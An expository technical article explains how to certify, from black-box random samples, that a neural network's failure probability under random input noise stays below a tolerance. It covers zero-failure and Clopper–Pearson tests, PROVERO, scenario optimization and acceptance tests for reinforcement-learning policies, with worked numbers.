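# Certifying neural network robustness to random input noise from samples, without access to the weights

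## What a certificate from random samples says

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the program fits a set of examples. Many networks classify images. They take a grid of pixel values and output a label, such as the type of a road sign. Cameras add random errors to the pixels, and a small error can change the label. Researchers in robustness certification try to bound how often this can happen, or to show that it cannot happen.

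To produce a sample-based certificate, a tester adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy version, records the outputs, and concludes with a stated confidence that the network fails on at most a stated fraction of noisy inputs. The tester doesn't need the weights, so a buyer or regulator can test somebody else's product. The statistics are old and simple, but the certificate is harder to interpret correctly because it contains two different probabilities and holds only under certain conditions.

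### The tester, the noise and the margin

Suppose a vehicle manufacturer buys a road-sign classifier. Its tester has one clean photograph of a 30 km/h speed-limit sign, 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 numbers. The tester can submit any image of that size to the supplier's server. To imitate camera errors, the tester adds to each number a random amount from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The noise distribution is the probability distribution of the resulting noisy photographs. The tester must be able to draw samples from it but need not know its formula. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2021) states this assumption explicitly. The tester could therefore use a camera simulator instead of a Gaussian, even if nobody could write down the simulator's distribution.

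The failure probability, p, is the probability that a draw from the noise distribution gives a wrong or unsafe output. It is fixed for a given network, photograph and noise distribution, but the tester does not know it. Definitions of "wrong" vary. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) compares the output with the true label, while *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a survey of the field, compares it with the network's own label for the clean image. Under Zhao's definition, a classifier that misreads the clean sign as 80 km/h and gives the same reading under noise has a failure probability of zero. The true label is therefore the better reference for a road sign.

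The tester needs only labels to count failures, but many classifiers also return a score for each class. From these scores the tester can compute the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any wrong class. If the right class, 30 km/h, scores 0.70 and the runner-up scores 0.20, the margin is 0.50. If noise changes these scores to 0.40 and 0.45, the margin is −0.05 and the network has failed. Anderson and Sojoudi call the margin the safety level and define it for any network whose safe outputs lie on one side of a linear boundary, such as a controller with a limit on its steering angle. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) subtracts in the opposite order, so positive values mean failure, and also counts a tie as a failure. Unlike labels, scores show how close each success came to failing. Scenario optimization uses this information to bound the margin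 itself. It takes a constraint that must hold with high probability and replaces it with the same constraint on each of N random samples.

An analyst who has the weights can use symbolic verification, which derives bounds on the output mathematically, with no sampling error. Suppliers often keep the weights to themselves. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes vendors who protect their intellectual property by delivering control software as a sealed program or a remote service. Its example is the mobile-phone network, where operators combine equipment from several vendors while governments increasingly demand proof that the software controlling the radio is safe. A tester in that position has black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and read labels or scores but cannot see weights or gradients (the rates at which the output changes with the input).

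### Why random noise is a subject of its own

Much of the certification literature concerns adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered slightly to cause an error. According to Zhao, researchers in this area ask whether any harmful alteration exists within a given distance of the clean input, how far away the nearest one is, or which alteration does the most damage. None of these questions involves probability. For sensor noise, the relevant quantity is the proportion of alterations that are harmful.

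Anderson and Sojoudi give two reasons for treating the cases separately. Measurement errors are random, not aimed at the network's weak points. Many noise distributions, including the Gaussian, also have no largest value, so the worst possible input will practically never occur, and a worst-case analysis may reject a network that almost never fails. They also cite the International Organization for Standardization's position, in its guide on safety, that absolute safety does not exist and that engineers should aim for a tolerable risk. The tolerance, ε, expresses that risk as the largest failure probability the certificate allows.

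Random noise can still do serious harm. Anderson and Sojoudi cite earlier measurements on networks for the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Small uniform noise produced error rates well above 10%, and Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, sometimes produced 100%. Their argument also implies that a certificate against noise gives no protection against an attacker, who searches for the rare inputs that fail.

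### The test with no failures

The simplest test draws N noisy photographs and passes the network only if it labels them all correctly. The tester wants to know how large N must be.

A single draw succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all N succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. Now take a network that does not deserve a certificate, so that p is greater than ε. Its chance of passing is less than (1 − ε)^N. The tester chooses an error allowance, δ, which is the largest chance that an unlucky sample leads to a false certificate, and requires

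(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 10^-5, the numerator is 11.513 and the denominator is 0.0010005, so the smallest whole number that satisfies the condition is 11,508. If the classifier labels all 11,508 independent noisy photographs correctly, the tester can state with 99.999% confidence (1 − δ) that the failure probability is at most one in a thousand.

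Neither the number of weights nor the number of pixels appears in the formula. The derivation uses only the fact that each draw either succeeds or fails, so a network with ten thousand weights and one with a hundred billion need the same 11,508 queries, though each query to the larger network costs more. The two probabilities have very different prices:

| Tolerance ε | Samples for δ = 0.05 | Samples for δ = 10^-5 | Samples for δ = 10^-10 |
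|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,146 | 2,292 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 11,508 | 23,015 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 115,124 | 230,247 |

Certifying a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many samples. Lowering the allowed probability that an unlucky test gives a wrong certificate, from 10^-5 to 10^-10, only doubles the number.

The test needs relatively few samples because it does not estimate p. Estimating p to within 0.001 at the same confidence using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, would take about 5.8 million samples, because the number required then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

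Networks that meet the tolerance often fail a test that allows no mistakes. A classifier with p = 0.0005, half the tolerance, has only a 0.3% chance of getting through 11,508 draws without a mistake. The chance of passing is 32% at p = 0.0001 and reaches 89% only at p = 0.00001, a hundredth of the tolerance. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the network violates the tolerance.

### When some of the samples fail

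Clopper and Pearson published the remedy in 1934. Suppose that k of the N draws fail. The tester asks which values of the failure probability remain credible after so few failures, and takes the largest. The upper bound u is the solution of

Σ C(N, i) · u^i · (1 − u)^(N − i) = δ, with the sum running from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer failures in a network whose failure probability is u. Statistical software solves the equation directly, because u equals the (1 − δ) quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k.

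The bound u can fall below the true failure probability p only when the number of failures is so low that a network with failure probability p would produce that number or fewer with probability less than δ. The total probability of all such low counts is also less than δ, so p ≤ u with confidence at least 1 − δ, for every N and every p. When k = 0, the formula reduces to u = 1 − δ^(1/N), the bound from the zero-failure test.

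Suppose the road-sign classifier mislabels 3 of the 11,508 photographs. The observed failure rate is 0.00026, and the upper bound at δ = 10^-5 is 0.00162, so the tester can certify a tolerance of 0.002 but not 0.001. The tester would have needed to plan for roughly 18,660 draws from the start to certify 0.001 while allowing up to three failures.

GS and colleagues calculate the same trade-off for a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 90%. A certificate requires 45 samples if none fails, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail. In the last case, the observed failure rate is 4.4%, and it takes many samples to distinguish that from 5%.

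Approximate formulas are risky at the low failure rates that matter for safety. The textbook interval, which treats the observed rate as Gaussian, has zero width when no sample fails, so even ten samples without a failure would give an upper bound of zero on the failure rate. GS and colleagues reject it for this reason among others, including that such intervals contain the true value less often than they should near 0 and 1. Mu and Lim likewise prefer the exact binomial calculation and criticize earlier work for using the plain failure rate in 100 samples as its estimate. Even if none of the 100 samples fails, they show only that p is below about 3%, at 95% confidence.

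This calculation is not specific to neural networks. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) uses it, under the name "holdout method", to bound how often a simulated oscillator's state leaves a region estimated beforehand. At an error allowance of 10^-9, the average bound was 0.0226 with 1,500 fresh samples and 0.0073 with 15,000.

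### What the two probabilities mean

A certificate involves what Dietrich and colleagues call "two layers of probability". One is the tolerance ε, which applies to future noise. If the certificate for the speed-limit sign is correct, each future noisy version of that photograph has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being mislabeled. Failures are still possible and, over a long enough period, likely. If p = 0.001, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 noisy photographs is 63%.

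The error allowance δ concerns the completed test. It caps the chance that a bad network passes because it happened to receive only harmless noise. A confidence of 99.999% is therefore not the probability that this particular network meets the tolerance. If a supplier submits a million different networks, all with p slightly above 0.001, about ten will pass, and all ten certificates will be false. Calculating the probability that a given certificate is true would also require an assumption about how common bad networks are.

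Reducing δ takes few extra samples, so the choice of ε usually matters more, and statistics cannot determine it. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of a whole system, including its backups and human supervision, and that the acceptable failure rate of a component has to follow from an analysis of that system. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a classifier with a failure probability of 0.001 per frame would misread 108 of them an hour on average. This could be harmless in a vehicle that acts only when many frames agree, provided the errors do not cluster, but unacceptable in one that brakes on a single frame.

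### The conditions

The derivation assumes that each noisy photograph is drawn independently of the others. Within one photograph, the errors on neighbouring pixels may depend on each other in any way, because the noise distribution describes the whole photograph. Consecutive video frames usually violate the assumption. For example, a thousand frames shot through the same smeared lens carry little more information than one. GS and colleagues, who test control software in a simulator, reset the simulator to a fresh random state before each trial so that nothing carries over.

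The tester must also fix the number of samples in advance or use a method that allows for repeated looks at the data. GS and colleagues suggest increasing the sample step by step while certification still seems feasible, but without a correction this can push the error rate above the stated allowance. Using their figures, a tester might accept the network after 45 draws with no failures, otherwise continue to 77 draws and accept with at most one failure, and otherwise continue to 105 and accept with at most two. Each test alone has an error allowance of 10%, but together they pass a network whose failure probability is just above 5% about 17.6% of the time, because it has three chances to pass. The same problem arises when a supplier adjusts a rejected network and resubmits it until it passes.

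The certificate holds only if the noise in use follows the same distribution as the noise in the test. A certificate for Gaussian noise of one strength does not extend to rain, stronger noise or a different camera without a further argument connecting the two distributions. Zhao asks testers to match their noise to the operational profile, the software engineers' term for the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use.

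Finally, the network has to stay the same. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026), which also treats the network as a black box, requires it to be fixed and deterministic after training. Counting failures also works for a network that makes random choices, as long as it makes them independently for each query; p then averages over those choices as well as over the noise. But a supplier who runs the classifier on a remote server can replace the weights at any time, and the certificate does not cover the new network.

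### One image or a population of images

The certificate described so far applies to a single photograph of one sign. It does not extend to a different sign, or to the same sign at dusk. Zhao calls robustness at a single input local robustness and contrasts it with a total measure, which averages the local values over the inputs that the network will receive. Mu and Lim propose the same kind of average, which they call tower robustness. It is the probability that the network correctly labels a random noisy version of a randomly drawn image.

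The zero-failure test applies to the average with the same formula. For each of the 11,508 trials, the tester draws a new photograph from the population of road scenes, adds noise, and submits the result. Several noisy versions of one photograph would not count as independent draws from the population. The photographs must also not have been used in training, since a network usually does better on images it was trained on.

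A low average failure probability can hide a small group of inputs that fail often. Suppose that noise never affects 99% of road signs but causes each of the other 1% to be misread 5% of the time. The failure probability over all signs is 0.0005, well within a tolerance of 0.001, but a driver who passes one of the vulnerable signs every morning faces a 5% risk each time. Levene and Harris's measure has the same limitation. They add Gaussian noise to a whole data set and look for the level that the mean squared error stays below in 95% of the noise draws, but a few badly affected images barely change a mean over a thousand images.

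Testers can instead examine many images one at a time and report the share that pass. Mu and Lim object that this figure is a probability about another probability, and they derive a bound on the average from it. If a share q of the population passes, the probability of a correct label over the whole population is at least (1 − ε)(q − δ)/(1 + δ). With q = 0.95, ε = 0.001 and δ = 10^-5, this comes to 94.9%. The bound in effect treats every image without a certificate as always mislabeled.

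Certifying that every image in a test set meets the tolerance is more demanding than certifying the average, because each additional test adds another chance of an unlucky sample. The usual correction is the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several statements is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), which deals with tampered training data, uses it to make Clopper–Pearson bounds hold for a whole test set. For 10,000 images and a total error allowance of 10^-5, each image gets an allowance of 10^-9 and needs 20,713 samples without failure. The total is about 207 million queries, compared with 11,508 for the claim about the average.

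## Counting failures: PROVERO and tests of reinforcement-learning policies

A test that allows no failures guards against accepting bad networks but rejects many good ones. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a program whose test limits both kinds of error. It needs only black-box access to the network and a pass or fail result for each sample.

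### A threshold and a gap

The tester chooses a threshold θ and a gap η, and PROVERO returns "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether the failure probability p is at most θ. The guarantee has two parts:

- If p ≤ θ, the answer is "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If p > θ + η, the answer is "No" with probability at least 1 − δ.

When p lies between θ and θ + η, PROVERO may return either answer, so a "Yes" certifies only a tolerance of θ + η. With θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, one of the settings that Baluta and colleagues used for small networks, the certified tolerance is 0.0011.

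PROVERO repeats one basic test. This test takes two candidate failure probabilities, a and b, with a smaller than b. It draws

N = (√(3a) + √(2b))² / (b − a)² · ln(1/δ)

samples and compares the observed failure rate with a cut-off between a and b. Chernoff bounds, which limit how far an observed rate is likely to stray from the true one, guarantee that a network with p ≤ a lands below the cut-off and a network with p > b lands above it, each with confidence 1 − δ. Since (b − a)² is in the denominator, candidates that are far apart need few samples.

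PROVERO starts with wide intervals for this reason. It first tries to prove that the network complies, using the interval from 0 to θ, and then that it does not, using the interval from θ + η to 1. If neither test succeeds, it halves both intervals by moving their outer ends toward θ and tries again. It skips any interval no wider than η, and when only such intervals remain, it compares θ with θ + η directly. Each test can give a wrong answer, so PROVERO divides δ by the largest number of tests it might run, and the union bound keeps the total risk of error below δ.

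PROVERO stops early when a network's failure probability p is far from the threshold θ. In an example from Baluta and colleagues, with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true p of 0.3, it returns "No" after 4,246 samples. Their baseline method, which estimates p and compares the estimate with θ, would need 55 million samples, or more than 1,083 hours on a network that takes 70.9 milliseconds per image.

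### What PROVERO cost in practice

Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 networks. Thirty-three classified MNIST digits and had between about 3,000 and 90,000 internal units. The other five classified photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and had 15 to 50 million units. For images that a network classified correctly, they drew uniform noise within a given radius and repeated the test at up to 11 radii, for 36,971 tests in all. PROVERO reached a "Yes" or "No" in more than 95% of the MNIST cases and more than 98% of the ImageNet cases, within limits of 600 and 2,000 seconds per test. They also ran ERAN, a program that reads the weights and tries to prove that no input within the radius fails. It ran out of time on all five ImageNet networks and was inconclusive on more than half of the MNIST images at radii above 0.05. ERAN attempts a much harder proof, however, so the comparison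 shows which question can be answered in the time available, not which program is better.

At θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the MNIST tests took 80,424 samples on average, with a median of 83,121. Summing the formula over every test in the sequence gives about 83,115, so the typical image went through all of them. PROVERO runs tests that can prove compliance early only if θ is larger than η, which was never the case in the reported experiments. A good network therefore could not pass early. It went through ten tests for rejection, which used about 53,550 samples, and then the final comparison, which used another 29,560.

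A single binomial test would have needed fewer samples here. At the same settings, it meets both parts of the guarantee with 10,550 samples and up to four failures allowed. PROVERO's sequence of tests saves samples when the network is clearly bad, or when θ is much larger than η and the network is clearly good.

The authors report that PROVERO used 687 times fewer samples than estimation, but that figure is partly due to an inefficient baseline. Their version of estimation takes 12 · ln(1/δ)/η² samples, or 55 million. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same precision with 10.6 million, which lowers the ratio to about 130. The ImageNet sample counts are uncertain. For VGG16 at θ = η = 0.001, the paper gives averages of both 657,885 and 737,297 samples, while the published formula allows only about 177,000 for a complete run.

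PROVERO also works on networks that make random choices. Baluta and colleagues tested one called PixelDP, which adds noise internally and computes a radius of guaranteed safety for each image. At five times that radius, PROVERO still returned "Yes" with θ, η and δ all set to 0.01. Baluta and colleagues describe this as a failure probability below 1%, but under their theorem a "Yes" at these settings supports only a bound of 2%. Each image took 20,753 samples and about 25 minutes.

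### Why an estimate costs more than a threshold test

Estimating p itself to within ±ε takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, by Hoeffding's inequality. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 10^-5 that is 6.1 million samples, compared with 11,508 for the zero-failure test. The 5.8 million given earlier is smaller because it bounds the error in one direction only.

| ε | Estimating p to within ±ε | Zero-failure test for p ≤ ε |
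|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61,031 | 1,146 |
| 0.001 | 6.1 million | 11,508 |
| 0.0001 | 610 million | 115,124 |

With N samples and a true failure rate of p, the observed failure rate is typically off by about √(p(1 − p)/N). Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, including p = 0.5, where this error is largest. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.

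The zero-failure test only needs enough draws to make a bad network unlikely to pass without a failure. A network with failure probability p = 0.001 averages 11.5 failures in 11,508 draws, and has a one in 100,000 chance of none. If the tolerance is ten times smaller, the test needs ten times as many draws to keep the expected number of failures at 11.5.

When the network is close to the tolerance, the number of samples again grows with an inverse square. PROVERO's last comparison needs a number roughly proportional to θ/η² when η is small, or about 7.5 million samples at θ = 0.1 and η = 0.001. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, consider sampling's ability to work on any network a major advantage, and they note that higher confidence requires more samples. However, a low tolerance and a network that barely meets it increase the number of samples more than higher confidence does.

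Testers who can see scores may want to know how often the score exceeds each possible limit. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, the observed share of scores below any limit is within ε of the true share, for all limits simultaneously. This is the same 6.1 million samples needed for a single estimate, so the tester can choose the limit after seeing the data without drawing more samples.

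Finding one limit that holds for nearly all inputs takes far fewer samples. *SAVER* (2024), a Python toolbox for sampling-based verification, includes an algorithm that computes a score for each of N random inputs and returns the largest. By the zero-failure argument, 11,508 samples are enough to state with 99.999% confidence that at most one future score in a thousand will exceed that maximum.

### How classifiers score under random noise

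The number of samples a test needs depends on how close the network's failure rate is to the tolerance, so it helps to know typical failure rates. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models on seven image datasets. The table gives its results for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The noise columns show the percentage of noisy images that the network labels correctly, averaged over the images it labels correctly without noise. These measured averages do not certify the network's robustness.

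| Training | Accuracy without noise | Uniform noise, 0.03 | Uniform noise, 0.08 | Uniform noise, 0.12 | Gaussian noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 97.64 | 76.19 | 47.07 | 30.60 |
| With Gaussian noise added | 93.32 | 99.41 | 96.22 | 85.32 | 70.46 |
| Adversarial | 83.83 | 99.63 | 97.89 | 94.85 | 91.54 |

Adversarial training trains a network on images that an algorithm has altered to cause errors. Even so, the adversarially trained network's average failure probability at the lowest noise level is 0.0037, compared with 0.0236 for the standard network. None of the three networks has an average close to 0.001.

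The averages hide large differences between images. At the lowest noise level, 89.8% of the images that the standard network gets right have a failure probability of at most 1%. Because the average is 2.36%, the remaining tenth must fail at least 14% of the time on average. A tester checking images one at a time could certify most of them at a 1% tolerance with a few hundred samples each, and would find failures in some of the others almost immediately.

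Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally beats training designed for random noise, and suggest that the latter may have little practical purpose. Their measure leaves out images that the network misclassifies without noise, because a wrong answer that survives noise is not robustness. But a wrong label can harm a road user whether or not noise caused it. If those images count as failures, the standard network labels 92.6% of all images correctly at the lowest noise level, and the adversarially trained network 83.5%. At uniform noise of 0.12, training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training are level at just under 80%. Under Gaussian noise of 0.12, the adversarially trained network leads by 76.7% to 65.8%. The best training method therefore depends on the noise and on whether errors on noise-free images count.

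### Stopping and repeating at will

A supplier whose network fails will want to try again. Suppose p is just above the tolerance and the test has an error allowance of 0.05. Each attempt with fresh noise then has up to a 5% chance of passing. Over twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is up to

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64.

A buyer who sees only the successful attempt would assume it carries 95% confidence. The same holds for retrained versions that are still above the tolerance, and for the repeated looks at a single test described earlier.

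The simplest remedy is to fix the number of samples in advance, run the test once and report the result whatever it is. If the supplier is allowed several attempts, the tester can divide δ among them, as PROVERO does with its internal tests. With δ = 0.05 and twenty attempts, each gets 0.0025. At a tolerance of 0.001, the zero-failure test then needs 5,989 samples per attempt instead of 2,995. If the number of attempts is unknown, the first can get half of δ, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, because these shares never add up to more than δ.

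A third remedy is a bound that stays valid whenever the tester stops. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. The tester picks a failure rate q that a good network might have, such as 0.0001 for a tolerance ε of 0.001. Each success multiplies the score by (1 − q)/(1 − ε), about 1.0009, and each failure multiplies it by q/ε, or 0.1. If p is at least ε, the expected score never rises from one draw to the next. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that such a score ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The tester can therefore check after every draw and issue the certificate once the score reaches 1/δ.

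For δ = 10^-5 this takes 12,786 draws if none fails, 11% more than the fixed test. Each failure adds about 2,560 draws but does not end the test. A tester who fixes N at 11,508 and then sees one failure has no certificate at that tolerance and cannot simply add more draws.

### Whole episodes as trials

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. The trained network, called a policy, reads sensors and issues commands many times a second, so one decision affects the next. In their October 2026 proposal for acceptance tests, GS and colleagues count complete episodes instead of single decisions. An episode fails if the policy misses its goal or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget. Counting both kinds of failure catches policies that look safe because they give up early, as well as policies that reach the goal but exceed the safety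 budget. One simulated car reached its goal in every episode without noise but exceeded its budget in 19.5% of them.

They tested four policies on each of three simulated robots: a walking "ant", a car and a simple point-shaped robot. Each policy came from a single training run of a different algorithm. Perceptual noise alters the readings the policy receives, and actuation noise alters the commands it sends, with both scaled to the range of each variable. They tried Gaussian and uniform noise in all nine combinations of perceptual and actuation levels of 0, 0.05 and 0.10, and a third, bounded kind at lower levels. For the car, they also varied mass, friction, delays and the layout of the course.

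Each combination received 10,000 episodes and a Clopper–Pearson bound, and a policy passed if the bound was at most 5%. The testers divided a total error allowance of 10% among the nine combinations in a grid (twelve in some of the car tests). Without any noise, only two of the twelve policies passed. The best car policy came close, and under Gaussian noise its results were odd:

| Noise on commands | Noise on readings | Failed episodes | Upper bound | Result |
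|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.60% | 5.10% | Rejected |
| 0.05 | 0 | 4.44% | 4.93% | Certified |
| 0.10 | 0 | 4.35% | 4.84% | Certified |
| 0 | 0.05 | 74.06% | 75.06% | Rejected |

The car passes with noisy commands and fails without noise, but noise probably doesn't help it. The differences between the first three failure rates are no larger than chance would produce in 10,000 episodes, and the 5% line happens to fall between their bounds. The car also failed the noise-free test only because the error allowance was divided among the settings. If that setting had been tested alone, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the car would have passed. Dividing the allowance is still right for anyone who wants to rely on the whole grid, but it doesn't correct for testing many grids. Four policies, three robots and three kinds of noise make 36 grids, and at 90% confidence each, up to three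 or four could contain a false bound.

Noisy readings raised the failure rate by far more than chance could explain. A point robot trained with the same algorithm failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and in 38.9% with Gaussian noise of 0.05 on its readings.

The definition of failure affects the result as much as the noise does, so a buyer who accepts the supplier's safety budget lets the supplier largely determine the result. For this point robot under the bounded noise, the average upper bound is 3.3% with a safety budget of 100, 19.9% with a budget of 50, and 47.5% with a budget of 25, the limit that the developers used in training.

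GS and colleagues also bound the average reward with Hoeffding's inequality, for which the number of episodes needed again grows as 1/ε². Without noise, the point robot earned an average of 21.72 over 10,000 episodes, but the guaranteed minimum for the average is −278.27. The gap of 300 is so large because they assume that the lowest and highest possible total rewards are 20,000 apart. Narrowing it to 3 would take 100 million episodes. The 10,000 episodes are therefore enough for an informative certificate on failures but not on reward.

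The time steps within an episode depend on one another, as consecutive video frames do, so 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each don't provide ten million independent trials. A car that noise has pushed off course, for example, is likely to be off course at the next step as well. Suppose a policy goes wrong from the start in 30% of episodes and runs perfectly in the rest. A tester who watches 45 consecutive steps of one episode and treats them as independent has a 70% chance of seeing no failures and certifying, at 90% confidence, a failure probability of at most 5%. If the tester ran 45 separate episodes instead, the same policy would pass about once in nine million tests.

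## Bounding the safety margin: the scenario method of Anderson and Sojoudi

Counting tests such as PROVERO reduce every output to a pass or a fail. When the network also returns scores, Anderson and Sojoudi use them to bound the margin. Their method produces a number m such that, with confidence 1 − δ, all but a fraction ε of noisy inputs have a margin of at least m. If m is zero or more, the failure probability is at most ε.

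### Three robustness levels

Anderson and Sojoudi define three quantities, all in the same units as the margin:

- The deterministic robustness level is the lowest margin that any possible noisy input can produce.
- The probabilistic robustness level, r̄(ε), is the largest number r such that a noisy input has a margin of at least r with probability 1 − ε or more.
- The approximate robustness level is the lowest margin anywhere in a set of outputs that the tester has chosen.

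Suppose exactly one noisy photograph in a thousand has a margin below 0.08, and the worst photograph has a margin of −0.60. The deterministic level is then −0.60, while the probabilistic level at ε = 0.001 is 0.08. Gaussian noise can produce any image, including a perfect photograph of an 80 km/h sign, so the deterministic level is negative for any classifier that can tell the two signs apart.

The tester cannot observe r̄(ε) directly but can bound it from below using an output region, a set that contains the network's output with probability at least 1 − ε. Anderson and Sojoudi call this set an ε-cover. The lowest margin in the region is its approximate level. The output's margin is at least this level with probability at least 1 − ε, so the level can't exceed r̄(ε). If the approximate level is zero or more, the network meets the tolerance.

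### From a probability constraint to N samples

Many output regions satisfy this definition, and some give much better bounds than others. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore choose the region by optimization. They fix a family of shapes, such as discs with an adjustable centre and radius, and look for the member that solves

maximize (lowest margin in the region) − λ · (size of the region)

subject to P(output lies in the region) ≥ 1 − ε.

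The weight λ sets how much the tester values a small region, which locates the output precisely, relative to a high margin. The condition in the second line is called a chance constraint. Checking it exactly would require the distribution of the network's outputs, which the tester doesn't have. Scenario optimization, a technique from control engineering, replaces the chance constraint with N ordinary constraints. The tester draws N independent noisy inputs, records the outputs y₁ to y_N, and requires the region to contain all of them.

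The number of samples needed is known in advance if the resulting problem is convex, which means that any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted and that a solver can't get stuck at a false optimum. Anderson and Sojoudi prove that three conditions are sufficient, provided that the penalty on size is also convex:

- Convex constraints define the permitted values of the adjustable parameters.
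- For any fixed output, the requirement that the region contain it is a convex constraint on those parameters.
- Mixing the parameters of two regions gives a region no larger than the corresponding mixture of the two regions themselves.

Discs satisfy all three conditions, as do balls in any number of dimensions and under any norm (a way of measuring distance). A union of two separate discs does not, because an output may lie in either disc. The conditions restrict only the region's shape. The network can be arbitrarily nonlinear, because only its recorded outputs enter the problem. A tester who wants an irregular region can still fit one and then count how many fresh outputs fall outside it.

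*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013), which covers sampling methods in control, also assumes that the sampled problem always has a unique solution, and notes that a tie-breaking rule ensures uniqueness. With discs, a solution that satisfies the constraints always exists, because any finite set of outputs fits inside a large enough disc.

Write d for the number of variables that the solver can adjust. The guarantee of Anderson and Sojoudi holds with confidence 1 − δ if

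N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + d).

More variables require more samples because a flexible region can fit the sample closely and still miss many future outputs. This formula is convenient but loose. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) gives a sharper result from the scenario literature, which bounds the probability of a false certificate by

Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N − i), with the sum running from i = 0 to d − 1.

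This is the probability of fewer than d failures in N draws when each draw fails with probability ε. Fitting d variables therefore takes as many samples as a counting test that allows d − 1 failures.

### The smallest sampled margin

The simplest family of regions consists of half-spaces, each containing every output on one side of a flat boundary. The safe set is itself a half-space, with its boundary where the margin is zero. If the region's boundary is tilted relative to that one, the region extends to outputs with arbitrarily low margins and gives no useful bound. The solver must therefore keep the two boundaries parallel, and only the distance between them is left to choose. The problem shrinks to

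maximize r subject to margin(y_j) ≥ r for every j from 1 to N,

and its solution is the smallest of the N sampled margins.

The whole procedure is to draw N noisy inputs, compute their margins and report the lowest. Anderson and Sojoudi acknowledge that a tester might have tried this without any theory. They also notice that a half-space in a ten-class output has eleven parameters, but only one affects the answer. Counting only that parameter lowers their sample requirement from 45,026 to 25,026 at ε = 0.001 and δ = 10^-5.

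The required sample size can fall further, because the exact bound with d = 1 is (1 − ε)^N, as in the zero-failure test. The reported number is too high only if every sampled margin lies above r̄(ε). By the definition of r̄(ε), each sampled margin lies above it with probability at most 1 − ε, so all N do with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. The next table compares the sample sizes in the paper's image experiments, which used δ = 10^-5, with those that the exact bound requires.

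| Tolerance ε | Samples in the paper | Samples by the exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 25,026 | 11,508 |
| 0.1 | 251 | 110 |
| 0.25 | 101 | 41 |

The extra draws lower the certificate, because the minimum of 25,026 margins is usually smaller than the minimum of 11,508. But if all 25,026 margins are positive, the sample supports a tolerance of 0.00046 instead of 0.001. A tester who planned for it beforehand can instead discard the six lowest margins and report the seventh lowest, still at ε = 0.001 and δ = 10^-5. This follows from the binomial formula for counting failures, and it lets a network pass with up to six failures. Researchers have extended sample discarding to convex scenario problems with many variables, and *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for such problems, cites several of their results.

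The smallest margin is zero or more exactly when none of the samples fails, so on the same draws the minimum-margin certificate and the zero-failure test always agree about whether to certify. The scores also show how close the worst sample came to failing. Suppose the lowest margin among 11,508 noisy road signs is 0.08, and the supplier then compresses the classifier in a way that changes any margin by at most 0.05. The certificate still holds for the compressed version, with a bound of 0.03, whereas a tester who had recorded only labels would have to repeat the test.

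Certified margins from different networks can't be compared directly, because they depend on the scale of the raw scores. If a supplier multiplies every raw score by ten, the labels stay the same but the certified margin becomes ten times larger. A buyer comparing two products has to put their scores on a common scale first, and even then the network with the larger margin doesn't necessarily tolerate more noise.

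### Several safety conditions at once

A digit classifier labels a 3 correctly only if its score for 3 is higher than its scores for the nine other digits. Each comparison is a separate safety condition with its own margin. In an appendix, Anderson and Sojoudi split both ε and δ equally among the conditions and solve a separate problem for each on fresh samples. With nine conditions, ε = 0.001 and δ = 10^-5, their formula requires 264,783 samples per condition, or about 2.4 million in total.

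The tester can avoid nearly all of this by taking the smallest of the nine margins for each noisy image. This number is negative exactly when at least one condition fails, so the one-variable argument applies and 11,508 samples are enough. Taking the minimum fits the paper's framework because, according to a footnote, any further calculation on the outputs can count as a last layer of the network.

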